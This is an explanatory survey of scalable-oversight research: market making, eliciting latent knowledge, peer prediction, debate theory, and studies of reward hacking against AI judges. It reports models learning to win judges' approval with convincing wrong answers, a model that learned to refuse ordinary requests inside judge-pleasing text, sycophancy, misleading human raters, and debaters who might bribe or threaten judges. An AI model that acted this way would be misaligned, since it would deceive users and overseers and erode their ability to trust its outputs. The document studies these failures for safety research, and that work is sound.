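### When traders vote on the outcome

Some markets pay out according to a vote on what happened, and the voters may have money at stake. *Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) models two traders, Alice and Bob, who each have a private opinion on some question. The contract pays $1 if both vote "Yes", 50 cents if they split and nothing if both vote "No". Alice trades first, then Bob may trade, and then both vote.

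Suppose they trade under Hanson's rule with b at $100 and a starting price of 50 cents. Alice raises the price to 80 cents. Bob can infer that she will vote "Yes", since she would lose money by voting against her own bet, so he raises the price to $1 and votes "Yes". Alice earns $47.00 and Bob earns $22.31. Together they take $69.31, the most the market's patron can lose, and neither has used a private opinion. Alice stops at 80 cents because, above that price, Bob would do better to lower it to 50 cents and vote "No".

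Alice's plan depends on Bob trading, because Chakraborty and Das assume that he votes honestly if he has no bet. If she has no idea what his honest vote would be, she tries to collude whenever the chance that he will trade is above 20%. If she is 82% sure of his honest vote, she does so whenever that chance is above about 4%. Below those thresholds, she does better by forecasting the vote, and her price then reveals what she knows. The thresholds would be different in a large vote, where each trader has less influence. But the problem is practical, and Chakraborty and Das point to Augur, a prediction market whose voters can bet on the questions they decide.

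Polymarket sends disputed outcomes to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. Voters in the majority earn a reward and the others lose a little of their stake, so the vote also pays for agreement. In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in trading asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The voters settled it as "Yes", although the two countries did not sign a deal until 30 April. According to press reports, one holder had used three accounts to cast about 5 million tokens, a quarter of the vote. Polymarket conceded that the result went against its clarification of the rules but gave no refunds. Observers disagreed about whether large holders had voted to win bets or to match the majority they expected. The reward for agreement would explain why even a holder with no bet might vote for the wrong outcome.

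### Predicting what a human will believe

In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger (2020) proposed training AI systems with a market settled by a person's opinion. The method uses two models. The market maker predicts what probability the person will give at the end of the process, and the adversary writes arguments to move this prediction as far as possible.

For the bridge, the market maker might start at 40%. The adversary cites the construction reports, the prediction rises to 65%, and the adversary earns a reward for the 25-point change. It then looks for an argument that would cause another large change in either direction. When the prediction stops moving, the human reads all the arguments and gives a probability. Training rewards the market maker for predicting that probability at each step. The developers then keep the market maker and discard the adversary.

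If training succeeds, the market maker's first answer already accounts for every argument the adversary could make. But the adversary must care only about its next argument. An adversary that moves the prediction from 40% to 70% with one honest argument earns 30 points. If it planned ahead, it could earn 90 by revealing the evidence selectively, so that the prediction rose to 70%, fell back to 40% and rose to 70% again.

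Hubinger hopes the result resembles what the person would believe on full reflection. He acknowledges that people might find false arguments more convincing than true ones, in which case the market maker learns to predict a false belief. He suggests letting the adversary question earlier copies of itself and inspect their internal workings, so it can earn rewards by exposing their lies.

A reader of the proposal raised the further difficulty that the human would need about 100 arguments to add 100 numbers if each argument could mention only two of them. Hubinger replied that an argument could cite the market maker's answers for each half of the list, so that the human only had to add two numbers. This works if those answers are right, and training would have to make them right by starting from smaller sums. It is harder to identify the smaller questions for a topic such as a foreign policy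 decision.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simple version with existing models. The same model played both roles for up to ten rounds, with no training and no human whose opinion it had to predict. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the final answer was more accurate than the first by an average of 6.1 points for Qwen models and 2.7 for OpenAI's. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b became less accurate on four of five datasets. Some of the gains may come from longer reasoning, since they are measured against the model's first answer. The researchers also assumed that the model would act in good faith, so the experiment does not test Hubinger's worry about persuasive falsehoods.

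### The honest reporter and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 Alignment Research Center report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a closely related problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes certain actions. Suppose a thief would take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the theft internally, because this helps it forecast the video, but the video will look as if the diamond is still there.

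The developers therefore train another model, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They reward it for matching the answers that people gave. An honest reporter would translate the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. A human simulator would instead predict what a person watching the video would conclude, and give that answer.

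| What happens | The person's answer | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

Suppose people are wrong about a share e of the training examples. A perfect human simulator matches their answer every time, while a perfect honest reporter matches it in a share 1 − e of cases. If the developers keep only examples that people certainly got right, e is zero and both get the same reward. If any mistakes remain, the simulator gets more. Adding examples of the same kind can't help, because each one either rewards the two equally or favours the simulator. Sudhir and colleagues regard training on human answers as equivalent to their scheme in which the judge hears no arguments.

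Which reporter the developers get then depends on something other than the reward, such as which one is easier for training to find. The honest reporter may need a complicated translation from the predictor's concepts into human ones, while the simulator needs a model of how people interpret a video. The Alignment Research Center considered penalising reporters for being complicated or slow, but for each idea it described a case in which training could still favour the simulator. Better-informed people would spot the photograph, but training on their answers could produce a reporter that simulates them and repeats their mistakes when a cleverer trick fools them. A perfect score in training is therefore no evidence that the reporter is honest, though none of this proves that training will produce a simulator.

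### Peer prediction with language models

Peer prediction avoids human answers altogether, so researchers have tried it on language models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, ask several models the same question and have another model, the expert, estimate how likely each answer is. One model's answer scores

ln P(other model's answer, given this answer) − ln P(other model's answer),

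averaged over the other models. A high score means that reading the answer helped the expert predict what the others wrote.

They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the ratings of a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

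A weak expert can be an advantage because it relies on the answers it reads. A misleading answer therefore damages its forecast more than it would a strong expert's, and scores worse. A strong expert can often work out the other models' answers alone, so reading one more changes its forecast little. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, AI judges asked to identify deceptive answers did worse than guessing when the answers came from models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with a size gap of more than 100 times.

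Their results also show where the method fails. With four Llama models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. Qiu and colleagues offer no guarantee against collusion. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 500-million-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the stronger expert. Across areas of mathematics, average scores rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.80), but for general knowledge they fell (−0.56).

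Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. For each true-or-false question, a user first stated an opinion. SmolLM3, a small model, then produced 64 answers, each with a prediction, and these served as the crowd. The user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of the test questions before training and 4% after. Accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

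The effect was much less consistent elsewhere. On the same questions, three of the four other models they trained hardly changed. They ran each experiment only once. When they dropped the prediction score, SmolLM3 gave one answer to nearly everything, much like the crowd that agrees on "Yes". When they kept only the prediction score, sycophancy fell almost as much as with the full formula, although that score doesn't depend on the answer. Their theory can't explain this. They also note that if the model's beliefs were wrong, the reward would preserve the error.

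The results are weaker still when researchers use these methods to choose between existing answers. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Shuo Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items. Every version of the truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a simple majority vote, though it gave a better idea of how confident to be. Liu attributes this to the models' shared training data, which breaks the assumption that their opinions are independent.

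Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and asked each question up to 25 times per model. Neither majority voting nor the surprisingly popular rule was consistently more accurate than a single answer. The models predicted each other's answers much better than they judged whether their own were correct. Ann used the same skill at predicting others to earn 80 cents for saying "Philadelphia", but she also knew that the right answer was Harrisburg, and few models had comparable knowledge. The researchers also showed the models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No letter was correct, yet some pairs of models tended to choose the same one, with correlations as high as 0.35.

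## What do AI models learn when they are selected for a judge's approval?

Developers more often train AI models with a simpler setup than peer prediction, in which one model answers questions and one judge scores the answers. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers to a question and the developers keep the one the judge scores highest. In reinforcement learning, they use the scores to adjust the model itself over many rounds. What the model learns then depends on which answers the judge scores highly.

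### Quality plus bias

Suppose a judge's score is

S = X + Z,

where X is the quality of the answer and Z is the judge's error. Only errors that differ between answers matter here. A judge who adds two points to every answer doesn't change which one wins, but a judge who adds two points for confident prose does.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much quality selection buys if X and Z vary independently and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Among answers with score s, the average quality is

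mean quality + (s − mean score) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error has twice the standard deviation of quality, its variance is four times as large, and the fraction is 1/(1 + 4). A fifth of each point gained by selection is then quality, and the rest is bias.

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 point for quality and 2 for the judge's error, and the error averages zero. The winner among 10 answers typically scores 3.4 points above average but is only 0.7 points better than average. The winner among 100 typically scores 5.6 points above average but is only 1.1 points better. A perfect judge would typically pick an answer from the same 100 that is 2.5 points better than average. The imperfect judge is right on average across all the answers but overrates the winner among 100 by 4.5 points, because overrated answers are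 more likely to win.

In this calculation, choosing from more answers always improves quality a little, but in practice quality has limits. Once the answers can get no better, perhaps because the model cannot solve the problem, any further gain in the judge's score comes from the judge's bias. Quality falls if something the judge overrates replaces something useful, as when an answer offers praise instead of a correction.

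### When more selection makes answers worse

Gao and colleagues measured this fall in an experiment with reward models. Developers train a reward model to predict human preferences, then use it to score another model's answers. Because human verdicts are expensive, the researchers used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its verdicts, selected answers that the smaller models scored highly, and tracked how the large model scored those answers. The large model's scores rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. Independent, normally distributed errors can't produce such a fall, so they can't be the only problem.

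They describe the large model's score, R, as a function of how far selection has moved the answers away from what the original model would write. They measure this by d, the square root of the relative entropy between the two. For best-of-n selection, the relative entropy is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The formulas that fitted their results are

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

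Here α reflects the early benefit and β how quickly it runs out, and both values differ between the two methods. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n selection and at ln d = α/β − 1 for reinforcement learning. With made-up best-of-n values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers and gains 1 point. Choosing the best of 22,000 gains only 0.75.

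The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both gave better results, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

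### Convincing wrong answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, compared a judge's opinion with the correct answers, whereas Gao and colleagues compared one model's opinion with another's. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered each school maths problem four times, then judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to the ones it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers to 1,319 new problems, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

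Rewarding the judge's approval caused the increase. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy stayed the same and accuracy rose by about three points. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were neatly laid out but had incorrect arithmetic. They were slightly shorter than before, so padding does not explain the new errors.

These errors also fooled judges that had played no part in the training. A Gemma judge accepted 76% of the wrong answers before the training and 92% after it. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 77%. Zhou also tried a panel that accepted an answer only if a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all did. The panel still accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers over three runs, and 55% in the run where it accepted the fewest. When Zhou trained the model on the panel's verdicts, the panel accepted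 73%.

Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's acceptance rate then exceeds the true accuracy by

(1 − a)f − am,

which can never be more than 1 − a. A model that is right 20% of the time leaves room for a gap of 80 percentage points, and in Zhou's experiment the gap reached 74. A model that is right 84% of the time leaves room for only 16, and there the gap was 9.

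The main experiment deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without working through the problem. This exaggerates the danger for tasks that a model does well, but developers also train models on tasks the models often fail. Zhou found a similar gap in programming without any training, when a small model reasoned freely about 120 problems. Choosing the judge's favourite of 16 programs instead of a random one widened the gap from 20 points to 59, while the share of working programs rose from 27% to 29%.

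When Zhou repeated the maths experiment with a Gemma model, the problem appeared in only three of five runs, where acceptance rose but accuracy did not. In the other two, acceptance did not rise. Google DeepMind researchers also saw the problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where a model trained against a single AI judge earned rising rewards as its accuracy fell.

### Making the judge answer first

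The Qwen judge accepted wrong answers to problems that it could solve. It got 93% of the problems right when working alone. Zhou first told it to recompute each answer before giving a verdict, but it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers in a test on 128 problems when it could see the model's answer. Zhou then made it write down its own answer before comparing the two, and accept only a match. Its acceptance of wrong answers dropped to 1.2%, even though the model's answer was visible throughout.

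If the judge reaches its answer independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which Zhou puts at about 7%. Zhou also used an independent judge for training, this time hiding the model's answer until the judge had solved the problem. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented the model from learning to convince the judge of wrong answers, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

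The remedy requires a judge that can do the task. In Zhou's programming test, committing to its own program first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's programs were wrong.

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested the remedy with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight short programs in each of 12 rounds, and the two best from each round served as examples for the next. Half of each program's score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which was run with a popular evaluation package as the package's documentation recommends. Gozel also ran hidden tests that did not affect selection.

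One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. In two runs, the judge gave 90 and 93 of the 96 programs at least 0.8 out of 1, but those programs failed the hidden tests. The winning program also merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1 to 2 and 3 to 4. The judge correctly described the line that did this and gave it as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to write its own program first, such failures fell to zero in both runs.

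On a second task, converting written durations into numbers, the remedy increased failures from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's program wrongly accepted badly formed input. In one run, the final programs passed exactly the same share of hidden tests as the judge's program. They had received high scores for matching the judge's mistake, much as the human simulator in the vault example is rewarded for matching people's mistakes.

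Even the success on the first task may have involved some luck. When Gozel separately asked the judge to solve that task three times, it succeeded once. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, succeeded all three times, and when it judged without committing first, only 4 of 96 programs fooled it. This suggests checking whether a prospective judge can do the task before trusting its verdicts. Gozel's study had only two informative tasks, so it can't establish how often the remedy of committing first would help in general. None of the 24 relevant judge set-ups that Gozel found in eight popular evaluation packages uses that remedy.

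### Judges that reason

Developers can have a judge reason at length before scoring a short story, which it can't check by writing its own and looking for a match. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether such reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit.

As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a large model's scores served as the standard. The large model here was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to reproduce the large model's reasoning. The researchers then trained three models to get high scores from each judge.

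Models trained with the judges that scored immediately followed the familiar pattern. They came to earn nearly full marks from their own judge, while the large model's scores for them rose and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this. With the reasoning judges, the large model's scores kept rising too, but the model that the researchers examined most closely had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that led judges to rate it highly. It did this in more than 100 answers that they inspected by hand.

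The trick also worked on judges from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The model ranked above several far stronger models despite having only 8 billion parameters. Rewriting the large judge's instructions to warn it about the trick didn't help. The other two models that Liu and colleagues trained did less well on the benchmark, so training with a reasoning judge doesn't always produce such an effective exploit.

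The reasoning judges had this effect only if they had learned from the large model's reasoning. Judges that had learned to reason without it produced the usual rise and fall. This may be because a closer imitation of the large model also reproduces more of its blind spots, so a model that learns to exploit the imitation can exploit the original as well. The experiment shows a weakness in using one AI judge to check another, since the large model's rising score would have counted as evidence of quality if nobody had read the answers.

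Testing how often a judge agrees with the standard would not have given much warning either. On a measure of agreement with the large model, the 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately got about 88, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge got about 86. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, offer one reason such tests mislead. They split human experts' explanations of their choices into separate points and counted how many an AI judge also made. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini gave the experts' reasons only about half as often. Even the best judges matched only around 40% of the experts' reasons.

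In one example, the task was to write advertisements of under 100 characters. The experts and o3-mini both preferred the response that kept to the limit, but o3-mini preferred it because it had a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters. A judge like this gives the right verdict as long as such headings are accurate. If developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, the model can earn the same reward by adding the heading to an advertisement of any length.

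### When people are the judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for approval also makes it better at misleading people. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. A reward model scored the arguments. The second model was rewarded when its programs passed the two easiest tests for each problem, which stood in for the simple checks that people make. The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the arguments in three minutes each, and 10 students to judge the programs in ten minutes each. The people judging arguments earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had a reason to find the truth.

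After the training, people approved of the answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. Readers accepted 41% of the original model's wrong answers and 65% of the trained model's. For wrong programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%, even though the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Those programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests that the students wrote.

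Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with this experiment. The training software had cut the stories so short that the model could not have known the answers to more than 85% of the questions. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, but their own paper hadn't mentioned it.

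Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in one of the story settings with a newer model, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the study with people, and they do not doubt that training on approval can teach a model to mislead. But their result changes how to interpret Wen and colleagues' figures. The original model could rarely find the right answer, so it could get a higher reward only by arguing more persuasively. When the newer model could find the answer and the reward model could check it, answering correctly increased the reward.

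### A flattering update to ChatGPT

People may also approve of an answer because it agrees with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates how this affects training. It assumes that training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In effect, training then multiplies the original probability of each answer by eᵝʳ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favors higher rewards.

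Suppose a user states something false, and the original model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. If agreement earns one point more than correction, training with β at 1 raises the rate of agreement to about 40%, and with β at 2 to about 65%. If correction earned the extra point, the same training would reduce agreement. A model that never agreed with the falsehood would not start to, because training in this calculation only multiplies the probability an answer already has. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement increases exactly when it has a positive covariance with eᵝʳ among the original model's answers, meaning that agreeing answers tend to be the highly rewarded ones. They suggest subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep agreement from rising.

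OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with other changes. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

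Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reaction, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check for flattery because it measured whether people liked the answers, which is what training had just rewarded. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery at the time. The company promised to add one, and to let testers' doubts block a release even when the metrics are good.

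### Choosing what to submit to Chatbot Arena

Companies can select for approval without training anything. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model and publishes a ranking that AI companies watch closely.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and could choose to publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4. This is best-of-n selection, with visitors as the judge. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The researchers also tried the strategy themselves, first by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different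 versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also simulates the advantage of testing several versions, but it gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. In the operators' own simulation, submitting 50 identical versions raised the best score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. They added that the gap between the two identical submissions was within the margin of error, and that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for.

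*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the operators' side, distinguishes two reasons why the best of many versions gets a high score: it may have been lucky in its votes, or it may be a better model. Luck disappears as new visitors vote, and helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. The operators promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, they would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release.

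This answers the complaint about luck, but a version can also win because it appeals to voters' biases. Suppose two versions are equally accurate and useful, but one flatters voters and so scores 30 points higher. Another 100,000 votes would measure that lead more precisely without removing the effect of the flattery.

Meta's entry is a reason to take this possibility seriously. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that the version of Llama 4 they had ranked was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the public version. The statement shows that Meta tuned the customised version for the kind of approval that the site measures, but not that this version was worse. Willison himself objects that a company has a strong incentive to game the ranking if it can submit dozens of versions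 and quietly withdraw all but the highest-scoring one. Withdrawing the other scores also prevents the public from seeing how good that company usually is at building models.

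## Can debate favour the truth when the judge makes systematic errors?

Debate, like Chatbot Arena, rewards winning the judge's approval, but it adds an opponent who gains by exposing mistakes. This favours the truth only if the judge recognises a mistake once someone points it out.

### Why lying should lose

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two debaters answer a question and then take short turns arguing for the judge's verdict. The debaters choose their own answers and may give the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood, but each must commit to its answer. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the honest program won 88.9% of six-pixel debates when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could change its claim during the debate.

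A debate also follows a single line of argument. If Alice recommends Alaska and Bob answers with Bali, Alice can't switch to Hawaii without losing, even if Hawaii is the best choice. She has to find something wrong with Bali. One refutation is enough to win, so the debaters can skip most of what they might have said and go straight to the point they disagree on.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a liar can expect to lose to an equally skilled opponent, and both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

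The claim that debate favours the truth rests on one assumption about arguments and another about the judge. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* states the first, that whenever an argument is bad, there is an explanation of why it is bad. But the explanation wins the debate only if the judge accepts it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates about logic problems in which an AI judge had picked the wrong side. The judge's own faulty logic caused 11 of these errors, and the honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

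### What the theory assumes about the judge

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a weak judge can settle a question that is too big for it to answer alone. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 1,000 (the answer is 168). The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but doesn't have time to test all 1,000.

Suppose Alice says there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 169, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. She splits that half in the same way, and after about ten rounds they are down to a single number. The judge checks whether it is prime and finds that Alice was wrong. If she had said 168, she could have given correct figures for every half, and Bob would have had no error to point to. For the primes up to a billion, the debate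 would take only about 30 rounds.

The general result replaces the judge with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. By itself, H can answer questions that are easy to solve, a class known as P. If a single AI adviser supplies an answer for H to check, H can handle questions whose answers are easy to verify, known as NP. In a debate about a question q, Alice wins if she has an opening statement x₁ such that, whatever Bob's reply y₁ is, she has a further statement x₂, and so on until H accepts:

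∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play and a polynomial number of turns, debate can answer every question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The theorem lets us choose a suitable H for each problem, and that H makes no errors on its small task. The result can fail if the judge has even one wrong belief. Suppose the judge thinks that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) but is right about every other number up to 1,000. If Alice truthfully says there are 168 primes in that range, Bob keeps pointing to the half that contains 91 until they reach it. The judge then rules that 91 is prime, and Alice loses. If she says 169 and counts 91 as a prime throughout, Bob cannot beat her.

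This judge is right about 99.9% of the numbers, but the debate rewards the wrong total every time. More skilled debaters don't help, because they find 91 more reliably. If the judge instead made occasional random errors, testing each disputed number several times would solve the problem.

Irving and colleagues knew that their theorem did not settle whether debate favours the truth when people judge it, because people are prone to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. One debater's refutation may also rely on premises that both debaters accept but the human judge does not. They infer from the theorem that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' skill limits debate, but they leave open whether humans are above that threshold. In case humans are below it, they suggest training judges, giving more weight to better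 judges, or finding out which questions people can't judge reliably.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares the judge's weaknesses to software bugs that a debater might learn to exploit. A debater could even try bribes or threats, whether or not it could carry them out, as long as the judge believed that it could.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The theorem also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, and researchers have made more progress on removing that assumption. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. In 2020, Beth Barnes described experiments at OpenAI in which dishonest human debaters could win with such arguments, known as obfuscated arguments.

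*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example that also involves primes. Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. Alice claims the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range, but not which. If he has to pick one to attack, he will probably pick one she is right about.

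In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each instead of having to pick one. Alice then chooses a claim whose probability she thinks Bob has set too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. She gains if she is right about the direction of his error and loses if she is wrong.

Suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each range a 90% chance of containing none. If Alice said that 90% was too low for some range, and a judge could check that range directly, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average gain of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is, and then the flaw is no longer hidden from both of them.

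More generally, Bob can find probabilities that Alice can't exploit for more than a small gain, using not much more computing power than she does. But some correct arguments then lose. An honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority stays the same even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed, but a mathematical proof may fail because of one bad step. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

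None of this corrects a biased judge, because human judgment settles the last round and the theorem treats that judgment as the truth. Suppose the final claim is that 91 is prime, and Bob correctly gives it a 1% chance. Alice says this is too low, the human wrongly judges that 91 is prime, and Alice gains 0.99. Bob would have done better by predicting the human's mistake. The paper leaves systematic human errors to future work.

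*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines the argument a developer would need to make to show that an AI research assistant trained by debate won't sabotage its work. The developer must show that training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies, that a system playing this way rarely gives wrong answers, that further training keeps the error rate low once the system is in use, and that the remaining errors can't cause a disaster. A judge's systematic errors undermine the second claim, because a debater's best strategy may then be to give wrong answers.

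Buhl and colleagues therefore list "good human input" among their main assumptions. They also limit the system to questions about AI research that involve no value judgments, where they expect people to have less systematic bias.

### Letting the critic overrule the judge

Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the original proposal, tried to weaken this assumption in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* in May 2025. He represents the human as a function

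H: X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. Asked whether 91 is prime, for example, the human might say yes 90% of the time and no 10% of the time. This covers both random errors, which asking repeatedly can average out, and systematic ones like this, which it can't.

Nobody knows in advance where all the systematic errors are. Irving therefore assumes only that there aren't too many of them:

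Pr(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, when x is drawn at random from μ.

Here μ is a distribution over questions, and ε is the largest share of them that the human can get wrong. If ε is 1% and μ weights every question equally, the human may be completely wrong about one question in a hundred.

In the debate, a proposer, Alice, defends a claim, and a critic, Bob, attacks it. Before they argue, Bob marks a set of questions that makes up at most a share ε of μ. If the human is later asked a marked question, Bob may replace the human's answer with any answer he chooses.

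Bob needs this much power to correct the human. The human errs on at most a share ε of the questions, so Bob can mark exactly those and replace each wrong answer with the right one. If Alice's claim depends on the human's errors, a good enough Bob can defeat it. But Bob can also mark questions that the human answers correctly. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can therefore win if and only if she has an argument that survives any errors on a share ε of the questions.

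In the example of the primes up to 1,000, if each number is equally likely and ε is 0.1%, Bob may mark one number. If Alice says that there are 169 primes, he marks 91, which corrects the human's mistake, and wins, as he should. If she says 168, the correct count, he leaves the mistake alone and wins again. Alice can still defend the claim that there are between 168 and 170 primes, because the human's answers give a total of 169 and Bob can change it by at most one.

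So the rule protects against false claims but also rejects some true ones, which means Alice's defeat doesn't show that her claim was false. That may be a good tradeoff. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that honest ignorance is fine but successful lies could be disastrous.

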